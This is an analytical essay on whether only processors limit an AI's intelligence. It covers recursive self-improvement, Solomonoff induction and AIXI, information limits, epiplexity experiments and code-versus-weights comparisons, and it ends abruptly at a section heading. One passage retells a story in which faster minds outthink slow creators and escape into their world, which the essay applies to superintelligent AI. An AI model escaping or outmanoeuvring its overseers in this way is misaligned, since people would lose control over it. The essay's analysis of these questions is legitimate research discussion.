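# Whether processors alone limit an AI's intelligence: compute, data, code and learned models

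## The claim that only processors limit an AI, and the terms needed to judge it

An artificial intelligence (AI) is a program that runs on processors, the chips that carry out calculations. Its ability depends on those processors, on the instructions people have written for it and, in nearly all current systems, on what it has learned from large amounts of text, images or practice. Researchers disagree about which of these sets the limit. One long-standing view is that a good enough AI could rewrite its own program until it had no improvements left to make, after which only the supply of processors would limit it. According to the opposing views, an AI learns most of its ability, so the limit lies in what there is to learn from. If processors are the only limit, an AI that started to improve itself could improve a great deal using existing data centres; otherwise, it would repeatedly have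 to wait for experiments to finish or for new observations to come in.

### The argument in steps

The case for the processor view runs roughly like this:

1. Thinking is computation. Whatever a mind does when it reasons or invents, a suitable program could do on a suitable machine.
2. An AI is such a program, and it can read and rewrite the program that does its thinking.
3. Designing programs is itself a kind of thinking. So each improvement leaves the AI better at finding the next one, and a good enough AI will find the improvements that exist.
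4. Hence, once the program is good enough, only hardware is left to limit it.

This is a reconstruction. Different writers supplied the parts, usually with qualifications that the short version drops.

The dispute depends little on step 1 and more on step 3, which can fail in a simple way. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If it is applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds (the figures are illustrative). More processors would not help, because the program has already found every improvement it can.

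There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. If the AI finds every possible improvement to its program, hardware is the only remaining limit, provided that the AI's ability depends only on its program and hardware. But if its ability also depends on knowledge of the world, such as how a certain protein folds or what customers in Lagos want, rewriting the program helps only as far as the AI can work out that knowledge from the information it already has.

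### From Good's machine to "seed AI"

The best-known version of step 3 comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

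Parts of this founding text of the intelligence explosion sound like the processor view, but Good expected the machine to learn rather than run a hand-written program. Good guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent, and imagined a machine improving itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Good also expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", to learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and to need teaching much as a child does.

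"Unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if a shortage of another input slows the process.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea of an AI that rewrites itself its usual name, "seed AI". His *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates the term to 1998. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines it as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Yudkowsky contrasted it with the growth of human culture, where knowledge makes more knowledge easier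 to get but the brains doing the work stay about the same. A seed AI would instead use the results of its work to improve itself. Whether this becomes a runaway process depends on whether each improvement lets the AI find enough new ones to reach the next level of ability.

Hardware matters in this account, but less than the claim suggests. Yudkowsky noted that an AI can absorb new processors in a way that a brain can't. The human line took about five million years to gain a roughly sixfold increase in prefrontal brain volume, relative to other primates. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Yet in the same passage Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is "more software than hardware". An AI at an early stage, whose self-improvement works like a mechanical search through options, would need exponentially more computing power for each equal step forward, and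 no amount of it would let the AI find new kinds of improvement. Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and admitted to having no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement lay. So most of the difficulty lies in meeting the condition in step 4, "once the program is good enough".

Other texts come closer to the bare claim. In Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), the default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then advances as fast as the material world permits. The book tells designers not to count on "human input or real-world experience" while the AI changes its own architecture. This is a deliberately demanding safety assumption, but it does describe a mind that improves without fresh information. A later definition, in *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky helped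 to start, has the AI improve by "recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the problem as one of returns on investment. Its summary named three things an AI could invest in (more computing power, faster computers and better cognitive algorithms) and did not include data.

### Three questions inside one claim

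"Only processors limit an AI" can be a claim about what is possible in principle, about current AI systems, or about a future system that improves itself. People switch between these claims, and the evidence for each is different.

With unlimited processors, brute force could do a surprising amount. Yampolskiy describes a method that goes through every possible program up to some length and keeps one that it can prove to be an improvement. Given unlimited processors, the method is certain to find a program that meets both conditions if one exists. It is hopeless on real machines because there are about 10^301 possible programs just 1,000 bits long, the length of a couple of lines of text. In principle, then, calculation can replace a great deal of cleverness. Whether it can also replace observation is a separate question, more for mathematics and philosophy than for measurement.

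For present systems, the practical question is how much better a developer's models would become with ten times the processors and nothing else, compared with ten times the data or a better method. Some older forecasts assumed that hardware sets the pace. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) describes a "hardware argument" used by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff. It holds that chips get cheaper at a steady rate until human-level processors are affordable, by 2040 say, and that human-level AI follows within 30 years. Sandberg and Carl Shulman raise the alternative possibility that software is the missing part, in which case cheap processors could be available before anyone works out what to run on them.

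The question about a self-improving AI is usually how far better software alone could take it on a fixed stock of processors. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway improvement of this kind on existing hardware. Its list of software improvements includes data as well as new network designs, training methods and the programs around a model. Someone who thinks data is the real limit would hardly count it as software, so two people can agree that an AI could improve "through software alone" and mean different things.

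The answers to these questions can differ without contradiction. Unlimited processors might make up for everything else, and a particular laboratory might still gain more next year from better data than from more chips.

### How a modern model gets made

The phrase "the program that does its thinking" in step 2 of the argument is ambiguous for a current system. The easiest way to see why is to follow one language model, like those behind chatbots, from start to finish.

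Programmers begin by writing code, the instructions for the whole process. Its central part is the learning algorithm, the procedure that turns data and calculation into a working model. The algorithm is short compared with the model it produces. The data is a very large collection of text, including books, web pages and computer programs. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights.

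The code then feeds the model a stretch of text. By multiplying and adding its weights, the model produces a probability for each word that might come next (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one). The code compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and works out, for every weight, which small change would have made that word more probable. It makes all these small changes at once and moves on to more text. In symbols, each weight w becomes

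w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For a text of N words it is

L = −(1/N) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that really occurred, p₂ to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one tenth the loss would be 2.30, so lower is better. What researchers care about is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, since a model could simply memorise the rest.

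After enough rounds the model predicts text well, but it doesn't yet reliably do what people ask. A second phase of training, called reinforcement learning, rewards good answers. The model attempts a task many times, and the code adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. The scores may come from people's ratings or from a verifier, a program that checks automatically whether an answer is right (for software, by running tests on it). Usually the weights then stay fixed while people run the finished model. These fixed numbers are the learned model, and they hold what the system has learned.

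All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training compute sets the model's weights. Inference compute runs the finished model, and more is needed when the model works through a problem at length or when many copies run at once. Experimental compute tests ideas for better models, for example by trying twenty versions of the learning algorithm on small models before choosing one for the expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could hold back progress by itself. Anyone who claims that compute is the limit therefore ought to specify which kind.

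The ambiguity in step 2 is now clear. If an AI rewrites the code around it, some gains come at once, such as running the same model faster or giving it better tools. But rewriting the learning algorithm doesn't change the existing weights, so somebody has to train a model again to benefit, which takes compute and data. The weights hold most of the model's skill, and they are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and that people change almost only by further training. A seed AI in the LessWrong sense edits source code, which is the smaller part of a modern model.

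Hardware was also only one of seven possible limits that Sandberg listed, along with others such as economic growth, software complexity and the gathering of empirical information. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), reproduced the list to argue that none of the seven was likely to matter much. Three alternatives to the processor view have lasted. The first is that the supply of good data sets the limit, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include among their bottlenecks. The second is that intelligence develops only through interaction with an environment, which is why the AI researcher François Chollet, as quoted by MIRI, rejected the picture of a "brain in jar". The third is that AI needs algorithms nobody has discovered yet. Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, suspected that AI was "primarily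 a software problem that will require new insight".

### Measuring ability

Judging whether something limits an AI's intelligence requires a way to tell when that intelligence has increased. Loss is the most precise measure available, but it measures only how well a model predicts a particular body of text, and the same fall in loss may matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for another. Benchmark indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combine scores on many tests into one number. They come closer to measuring what people want from AI, but one point on such an index has no natural meaning.

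A third measure uses the length of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI spends on them.

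Time horizons are easy to understand, but equal multiples of them don't represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

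Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on work with checkable answers kept improving exponentially. That is the trend to watch if a self-improving AI mostly needs to write fast, correct code, but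 it could be badly misleading if the AI needs to pick good research directions.

Even in a domain with one agreed measure, the choice of scale can decide how progress looks. A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, plots the strength of chess programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. The returns look poor on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, but the same line represents exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Each 100 points multiply those odds by about 1.78, so 1,000 points multiply them by more than 300. Both descriptions are correct, but the argument about self-improvement depends on how much a stronger system speeds up the search for a still stronger one,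 which neither measures.

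## What computation can supply without observation, and what it cannot

If only processors limit an AI, more computation must be able to replace observation. It can for some problems, such as finding the best move in a chess position. The rules determine the answer, so a program could find it by following every legal continuation to its end, marking the final positions as wins, draws or losses, and working backwards. Real machines lack only the time to do this.

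If a safe's owner chose a 20-bit code by tossing a coin 20 times, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely codes. A first guess therefore has one chance in 1,048,576 of being right, whether it is computed on a pocket calculator or in the largest data centre. Trying codes on the lock helps, but each try is an observation because it reveals whether the code is right.

Encryption shows both what computation can supply without observation and what it cannot. If someone encrypts an English letter with a 128-bit key, an eavesdropper with unlimited processors can try all 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10^38, and keep the one that turns the message back into English. The intercepted message already held all the information. But a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, so in practice the eavesdropper can't read the letter unless somebody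 finds a flaw in the cipher. If the key is random and as long as the letter, even unlimited processors can't recover the letter, because every possible letter of that length comes out under some key and the eavesdropper can't tell which one the sender wrote.

Most real problems have some parts that computation can solve alone and others that require observation. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard to define properly. Hutter's theory is an attempt to define them. It also describes the best case for the processor view, a reasoner with unlimited computation.

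### A reasoner with unlimited processors

Hutter built on the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 published a way to predict a stream of data without knowing anything about its source. Solomonoff induction goes like this:

1. List every program that some fixed general-purpose computer could run, and treat each one as a theory of where the data comes from.
2. Give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that every extra bit halves the weight.
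3. Observe some data, and drop every program whose output disagrees with it.
4. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the remaining programs. Then observe that bit and return to step 3.

If the only two programs left were 10 and 13 bits long and disagreed about the next bit, the shorter would outweigh the longer by 8 to 1, so its prediction would get a probability of 8/9. In symbols, the total weight behind a string of data x is

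ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the list of theories includes one for essentially any conceivable natural environment, since every known physical system follows rules that a computer could run.

If the shortest program that generates the data has K bits, it starts with weight 2^(−K) and is never eliminated, because it always matches the data. Each time the method gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the total weight of the surviving programs at least halves. That total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−K), so this can happen at most K times. In a world that runs on a 1,000-bit program, the method therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long it runs. For partly random worlds, Hutter shows that the squared differences between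 the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 K over all time.

That is very few errors by the standards of any real learner. But the method can't avoid them by computation alone, because before the first observation it has only a preference for short programs. For the safe, it would favour a simple code such as twenty zeros, even though a coin is no more likely to produce that code than any other.

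Hutter's AIXI extends the scheme from predicting to acting. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. At each turn AIXI keeps every program q that could be the environment and that reproduces the whole history so far. It then looks for the plan p with the largest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the total future reward that the plan would collect in environment q. AIXI takes the plan's first action, sees what happens and plans again.

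Acting is harder than predicting, and Hutter notes that no acting agent can have a guarantee as good as the one for prediction. An agent's actions affect what it observes, so one bad action can cut it off from the evidence it would need to correct its mistake. For example, if an agent must choose between two doors that each lock permanently behind it, unlimited computation won't reveal which room is better.

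Nobody can run AIXI, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". This is because step 3 of the list above requires knowing what every program will output. Some programs run for ever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can tell them from programs that are merely slow. A computer could run all the programs side by side and add up the weights of those that have matched the data so far. The sum would rise towards the right value, but nobody could know how close it was.

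Hutter's runnable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per turn. Hutter proved it superior to any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time per turn is on the order of t · 2^l. With l = 1,000, the factor 2^l is about 10^301, the same number that made Yampolskiy's search through all programs hopeless. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an earlier paper by Hutter, describes this factor as the ratio between a universal system and one built for an environment its designer already knows. Computation can therefore make up for not knowing the environment, but the computing time doubles with every bit added to l, and the agent must keep receiving observations.

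The starting weights also depend on the choice of programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The two lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator, so enough data makes the choice irrelevant. But with little data, when we would most want reasoning to make up for what is missing, the language can decide the answer. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this with the fact that no computable approximation behaves like Solomonoff induction in the long run, and concludes that the theory is either subjective or useless as a practical guide. That seems a fair criticism of Solomonoff induction as a method to follow. It is a weaker objection to using the theory as an upper limit, because if a reasoner with unlimited processors can't reliably do something without data, a real one can't either.

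### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

Perhaps a short, clever program could do nearly as well as Solomonoff induction, and a self-rewriting AI could find it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, ruled this out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Write K(p) for the length of the shortest program that does what the predictor p does. Legg's theorem is that if p can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, then

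K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. To "learn" a sequence here means to make only finitely many errors on it. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the earlier bits, so p is always wrong. The program that generates this sequence consists of p plus a few instructions, so it is only slightly longer than p. If p were much shorter than n bits, this program would also be shorter than n bits, yet p could not learn its sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

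The result also applies to an AI that rewrites itself with no input from outside. Anyone could reproduce the new version by running the original program for the same length of time, so the new version contains no more information than the original plus the few bits needed to state how long it ran. It may become much faster or better organised, but there will still be sequences only slightly more complex than its first version that it can't learn.

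In practice that ceiling is high. A one-megabyte program is 8 million bits long, and the basic laws of physics can probably be written in far fewer. The proof also uses a sequence built to defeat one particular predictor, and we have no reason to expect nature to behave like that. Legg also shows that at every level of complexity there are sequences a simple predictor can learn. For example, a predictor that always answers "0" learns every sequence that ends in endless zeros, no matter what came before. So the theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but not one that does very well in a world like this one.

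The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, seem like a stronger barrier. They show that every method of learning or search does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose someone sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with those bits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Every guessing rule is therefore right half the time, averaged over all eight sequences.

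The no-free-lunch theorems establish that a learner needs some preference among sequences before learning starts, and that calculation alone can't show that preference to be the right one. They don't show that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes conclude, because they give all sequences equal weight, which amounts to assuming that every sequence comes from coin tosses. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by even 10 bits, so an average over all problems is an average over noise, and no one expects to learn from noise. Solomonoff induction avoids this problem because it favours short programs. Animals presumably got their preferences from evolution, and AIs get theirs from programmers and from earlier data.

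### How far a few observations can go

Given a reasonable preference, a reasoner must observe at least log₂ N bits to tell N equally likely hypotheses apart, because the answer to one yes-or-no question can't be expected to rule out more than half of those that remain. The safe needs 20 bits. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky uses the example of 100 million possible theories, which need about 27 bits. A test that a false theory passes only once in a million times would still leave about a hundred false theories.

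Yudkowsky applied this argument to Einstein, who was sure of general relativity before the eclipse observations of 1919. He argued that Einstein must already have had enough evidence to pick those equations out of so many, and so enough to be confident in them. Commenters objected that Einstein could have guessed luckily, since many physicists have defended beautiful theories that were wrong, and few people remember them. The objection is sound as far as Einstein's confidence goes, but a lucky guess isn't a reliable way to find the truth, and a reasoner still needs enough bits of evidence to find it reliably.

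The minimum set by this count is small. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people learn a great deal from little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one a second, spelling out binary digits. After about a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived. People notice that the bits come in groups of 32, that neighbouring groups resemble each other, and that the whole message looks like a picture. Over the following decade they work out that it probably shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives ten years after the first, then a third, and by the fifth they can predict roughly what the next will look like. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans have half a billion years to think for every three of the aliens' days, and they use that time to escape into the aliens' world.

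Yudkowsky applies his story to AI, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. He concedes that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from limited data, but places it far above anything humans have approached.

The story also contains evidence for the other side. After years of work by a planet of geniuses, two theories of the first picture remain, one based on the five-dimensional space and the other on a grid of cells evolving by a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the second picture, rather than more thought, settle which theory is right. The third picture then forces a major revision of the winning theory's physics.

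titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published the best-known reply. It grants that the first frame excludes an enormous number of possible worlds and that the next two show objects and motion. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 21 contains almost nothing that the first 20 didn't. And the frames leave out what matters for gravity. Two apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10^(−12) newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with roughly ten billion times that force. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the draught.

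A preference for simple theories makes the correct theory of gravity even harder to infer from the video. Both apples fall the same way at the same rate and don't approach each other, which fits "the ground pulls on everything" and "the camera is in an accelerating spaceship". "All masses attract" fits only if there is also an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. General relativity is harder still to infer, since it differs from Newton's theory in effects such as the bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree. titotal then admits that the apple and the grass in the article's pictures were computer graphics, made with software that contains no theory of gravity in the relevant sense, so there was no such theory to deduce from them.

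Defenders of the story correctly answer that a real photograph shows more than an apple. It also records shadows, reflections and colours, and takes up a few megabytes, while the equations might take up less than a kilobyte. The difficulty is that a theory that explains the picture also has to account for the camera, the planet and the apple tree, which probably takes many more bits than the laws do. A simpler law with a simpler account of the camera can be the shorter explanation overall. Yudkowsky is probably right that general relativity would be somewhere on the superintelligence's list, but titotal is probably right that the superintelligence would not know it to be true and could not act on it.

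Two puzzles on LessWrong show the difference between having enough data and being able to use it. In the first, readers had to work out which short program had produced a binary file, and they did so quickly. Each number in the file depended in a simple way on two earlier ones. In the second, *Challenge*, the program was about as short and used little beyond whole-number arithmetic, but took nearly ten minutes to produce the file. The poster would have been "shocked if anyone solved this one", and said that part of the point was how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. A long file from a short program usually holds more than enough bits to identify the program, so the obstacle is the search, as with the cipher.

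### What processing can add to data

Information theory has a classical result that seems to settle how far computation can replace observation. Let W be the fact someone wants to know, X the data about it, and Y anything computed from X without another look at W. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. This is the data processing inequality. If a security camera caught 12 of the 20 bits of the safe's code, software can sharpen the picture, but no software will extract a thirteenth. A similar rule holds for single objects: the shortest description of f(x) is at most as long as those of x and f together, plus a constant.

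AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the game's rules and self-play, but the rule above, taken at face value, implies that it should have learned next to nothing. The rule also implies that training on model-written text is pointless, because such text can't contain anything beyond the model and its prompts. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to a hidden assumption in the classical measures of information, which describe an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, the rules of chess and complete mastery of chess are the same information.

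Their replacement starts from a way of sending data to somebody. First send a program that predicts the data, then send the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. For an observer who can afford only T steps of computation, choose the program P*, among those that run within T steps, with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the expected length of the corrections. Finzi and colleagues call |P*|, the length of the program that minimizes the total, the epiplexity of the data. It measures the structure that this observer can extract. The expected length of that program's corrections measures what looks random to the same observer, who might find structure there with more time.

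A string such as 010101… has little epiplexity and needs only short corrections. Pure noise has long corrections but almost no epiplexity, because "every bit is a coin toss" is a very short program. How much noise a string contains depends on the observer. If a good random-number generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the classical measure counts at most 128 bits, but an observer without time to search for the seed faces nearly a million bits of noise. For that observer, the computation has added noise but nothing worth learning.

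The researchers measured epiplexity by training neural networks and tracking their loss. If the loss never falls, the data is noise to that network. If it drops at once and stays flat, the pattern is simple. A long, slow fall means the network is learning a lot, and the area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of how much. A stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long and typically gives values several times smaller, though the two estimates correlate well.

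The clearest experiment uses a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules of this kind. The researchers applied one rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained a language model to predict the last row from the first:

| Rule | What the loss did | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
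|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | fell quickly, then stayed flat | low | low |
| 30 | did not fall | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | kept falling slowly | medium | high |

All three datasets came from near-identical programs that did the same amount of calculation. So computation can create structure that a limited learner can use, but it isn't guaranteed to, and the length of the rule doesn't indicate whether it will.

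Other experiments show networks learning to do things that the program that generated the data never did. They are modeled on the murder mystery, whose writer may pick the murderer first and write the clues to fit, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. In one test, the researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table of probabilities and showed the network only part of the table. The network learned to read off the visible part and to estimate the missing part from the sequence, although the generating program does no estimation. Epiplexity was highest when they hid some but not all of the table. In a harder version, they hid some of the starting cells of rule 30. The network could work these out too, but the training compute it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

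Even the order of the data affects what a network learns. The researchers trained some networks on records of chess games that listed the moves first and the final position last, and others on records that put the final position first. In classical information theory, both versions contain the same information. Working out the position from the moves is routine, but recovering the moves from the position takes something closer to understanding. The networks given the position first made worse predictions but learned more. After further training, they did about as well as the other networks on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

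The last experiment, again with rule 54, most directly tests the trade-off between processors and learning. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicts the final row directly with one that can write out the intermediate rows. With modest compute, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose as compute grew. The researchers think it was learning the moving patterns that appear under rule 54 and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step network suddenly did better and epiplexity collapsed, probably because that network had found the short rule and was running it. On this reading, much of what a limited system learns consists of shortcuts around calculations it lacks the compute to run, and with enough processors the code would be sufficient.

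Finzi and colleagues allow that a simulation of basic physics might replace all the structure in natural data, but it would take an absurdly large amount of compute, and they doubt that any physical observer could ever run one. Within realistic budgets, they expect more compute to reveal more structure, which they measure as epiplexity, but only up to a point. Extrapolating from published formulas for how loss falls, they find that the epiplexity of a fixed dataset levels off as compute grows, at a value that depends on the dataset's size.

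The theory is less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exists, but they prove only very slow growth, and they assume that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure there is, not whether it is useful. The data processing inequality still holds, so a network that learns a great deal about rule 54 by training on its output learns nothing new about what customers in Lagos want.

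### Problems that more processors barely help with

Some answers are fully determined by the data or the rules but take too much computation to find. When each added bit doubles the computation needed, as in guessing encryption keys, a million times as many processors can handle only about 20 more bits. The same increase can handle problems 1,000 times larger if the computation grows with the square of the problem's size.

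The writer Ramez Naam used this to argue against runaway AI. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. Even with the fastest and crudest methods, the time needed grows with the square of the problem's size, and exact methods scale far worse. Designing minds may be similar. If the effort grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, an AI with twice the ability of the team that made it could design a successor with only √2 ≈ 1.41 times the team's ability, or about 70% of its own, so improvement would stall.

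The essayist Gwern Branwen, who quotes Naam at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the last step of Naam's argument makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself. The copy would have 100% of its ability and take almost no effort to make. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that each further improvement takes longer on a fixed set of processors. That may slow an AI down without keeping it near the human level.

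Gwern's broader objection is that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet researchers have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the best possible length. Small advantages can also have large effects. With both at their peak ratings, a 2016 chess program would be expected to score about 94% against the world champion Magnus Carlsen, which means winning about 99.8% of five-game matches. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although the return on each neuron probably did not stay constant as brains grew, the difference has had large effects on the planet.

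This is a convincing reply to the idea that complexity keeps AI weak, but it gives much less support to the claim that only processors matter. Buying more hardware is one of Gwern's ways around a hard problem, but most of the others don't involve hardware. Approximations and methods for special cases are better code. Painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't get lost changes the environment. AlphaFold 2 succeeded at protein folding, another of Naam's examples, by learning from structures that laboratories had already measured, so observations replaced a calculation that was too large for anyone to run.

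For a few problems, an approximate answer is worthless. Decrypting a message with a 128-bit key that has one wrong bit produces noise, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the cipher or get the key some other way. The leaked documents that Gwern cites show that the US National Security Agency often chose the second option, stealing keys, tapping cables and intercepting computers in the post.

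## How much of an intelligence is written as code and how much is learned

An AI that rewrites its code must still train again to change what it has learned, so how much it could improve by rewriting depends partly on how much of its ability is in the code. The sizes of the code and the learned part are easy to compare in a small open model.

nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One file of about 330 lines defines the network and another of similar length trains it. Together they take up roughly 30 kilobytes. The finished model has 124 million weights of 4 bytes each, and its training text is about 9 billion tokens from the web.

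Meta's Llama 3.1, a much larger open model, has 405 billion weights of 2 bytes each and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of around 4 bytes each. Meta has not published all the training code, so the table uses an estimate of a million lines of 40 bytes each, which is probably too high.

| | Small GPT-2 (nanoGPT) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 30 kilobytes | 40 megabytes (assumed) |
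| Weights | 500 megabytes | 810 gigabytes |
| Training text | 40 gigabytes | 60 terabytes |
| Weights ÷ code | about 17,000 | about 20,000 |
| Text ÷ weights | about 80 | about 74 |

These counts are open to dispute. nanoGPT relies on a large software library, but the library only does general jobs such as multiplying matrices, and another of Karpathy's programs trains the same model without it in about 1,000 lines. The weights also take up more bytes than necessary. Rounding each one to 4 bits usually makes a model only slightly worse, and would shrink the small model to 62 megabytes, still 2,000 times the size of its code.

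Nearly all of the model's specific skill is in the weights. Without them, the code would produce random tokens, whereas a programmer who knew the design could rewrite the few hundred lines of code in a few days if only the weights were left.

A small amount of code can matter a great deal. One setting in nanoGPT stops the network from looking ahead in the text. With that setting off, the network can see the word it is supposed to predict, so it learns to copy. Its loss falls almost to zero, even on new text, but it can't write a sentence. Changing one word of code can therefore ruin all 124 million weights, and a good change to the learning algorithm can improve all of them.

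The size of a model's weights doesn't show where their contents came from. AlphaZero's weights were much larger than the rules of chess, but their contents came from calculation. A language model, by contrast, must have learned facts such as the history of France from its training text. Anyone could regenerate its weights from the code, the text and the random starting numbers, and 30 kilobytes of code is too small to hold that history.

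### Content against architecture

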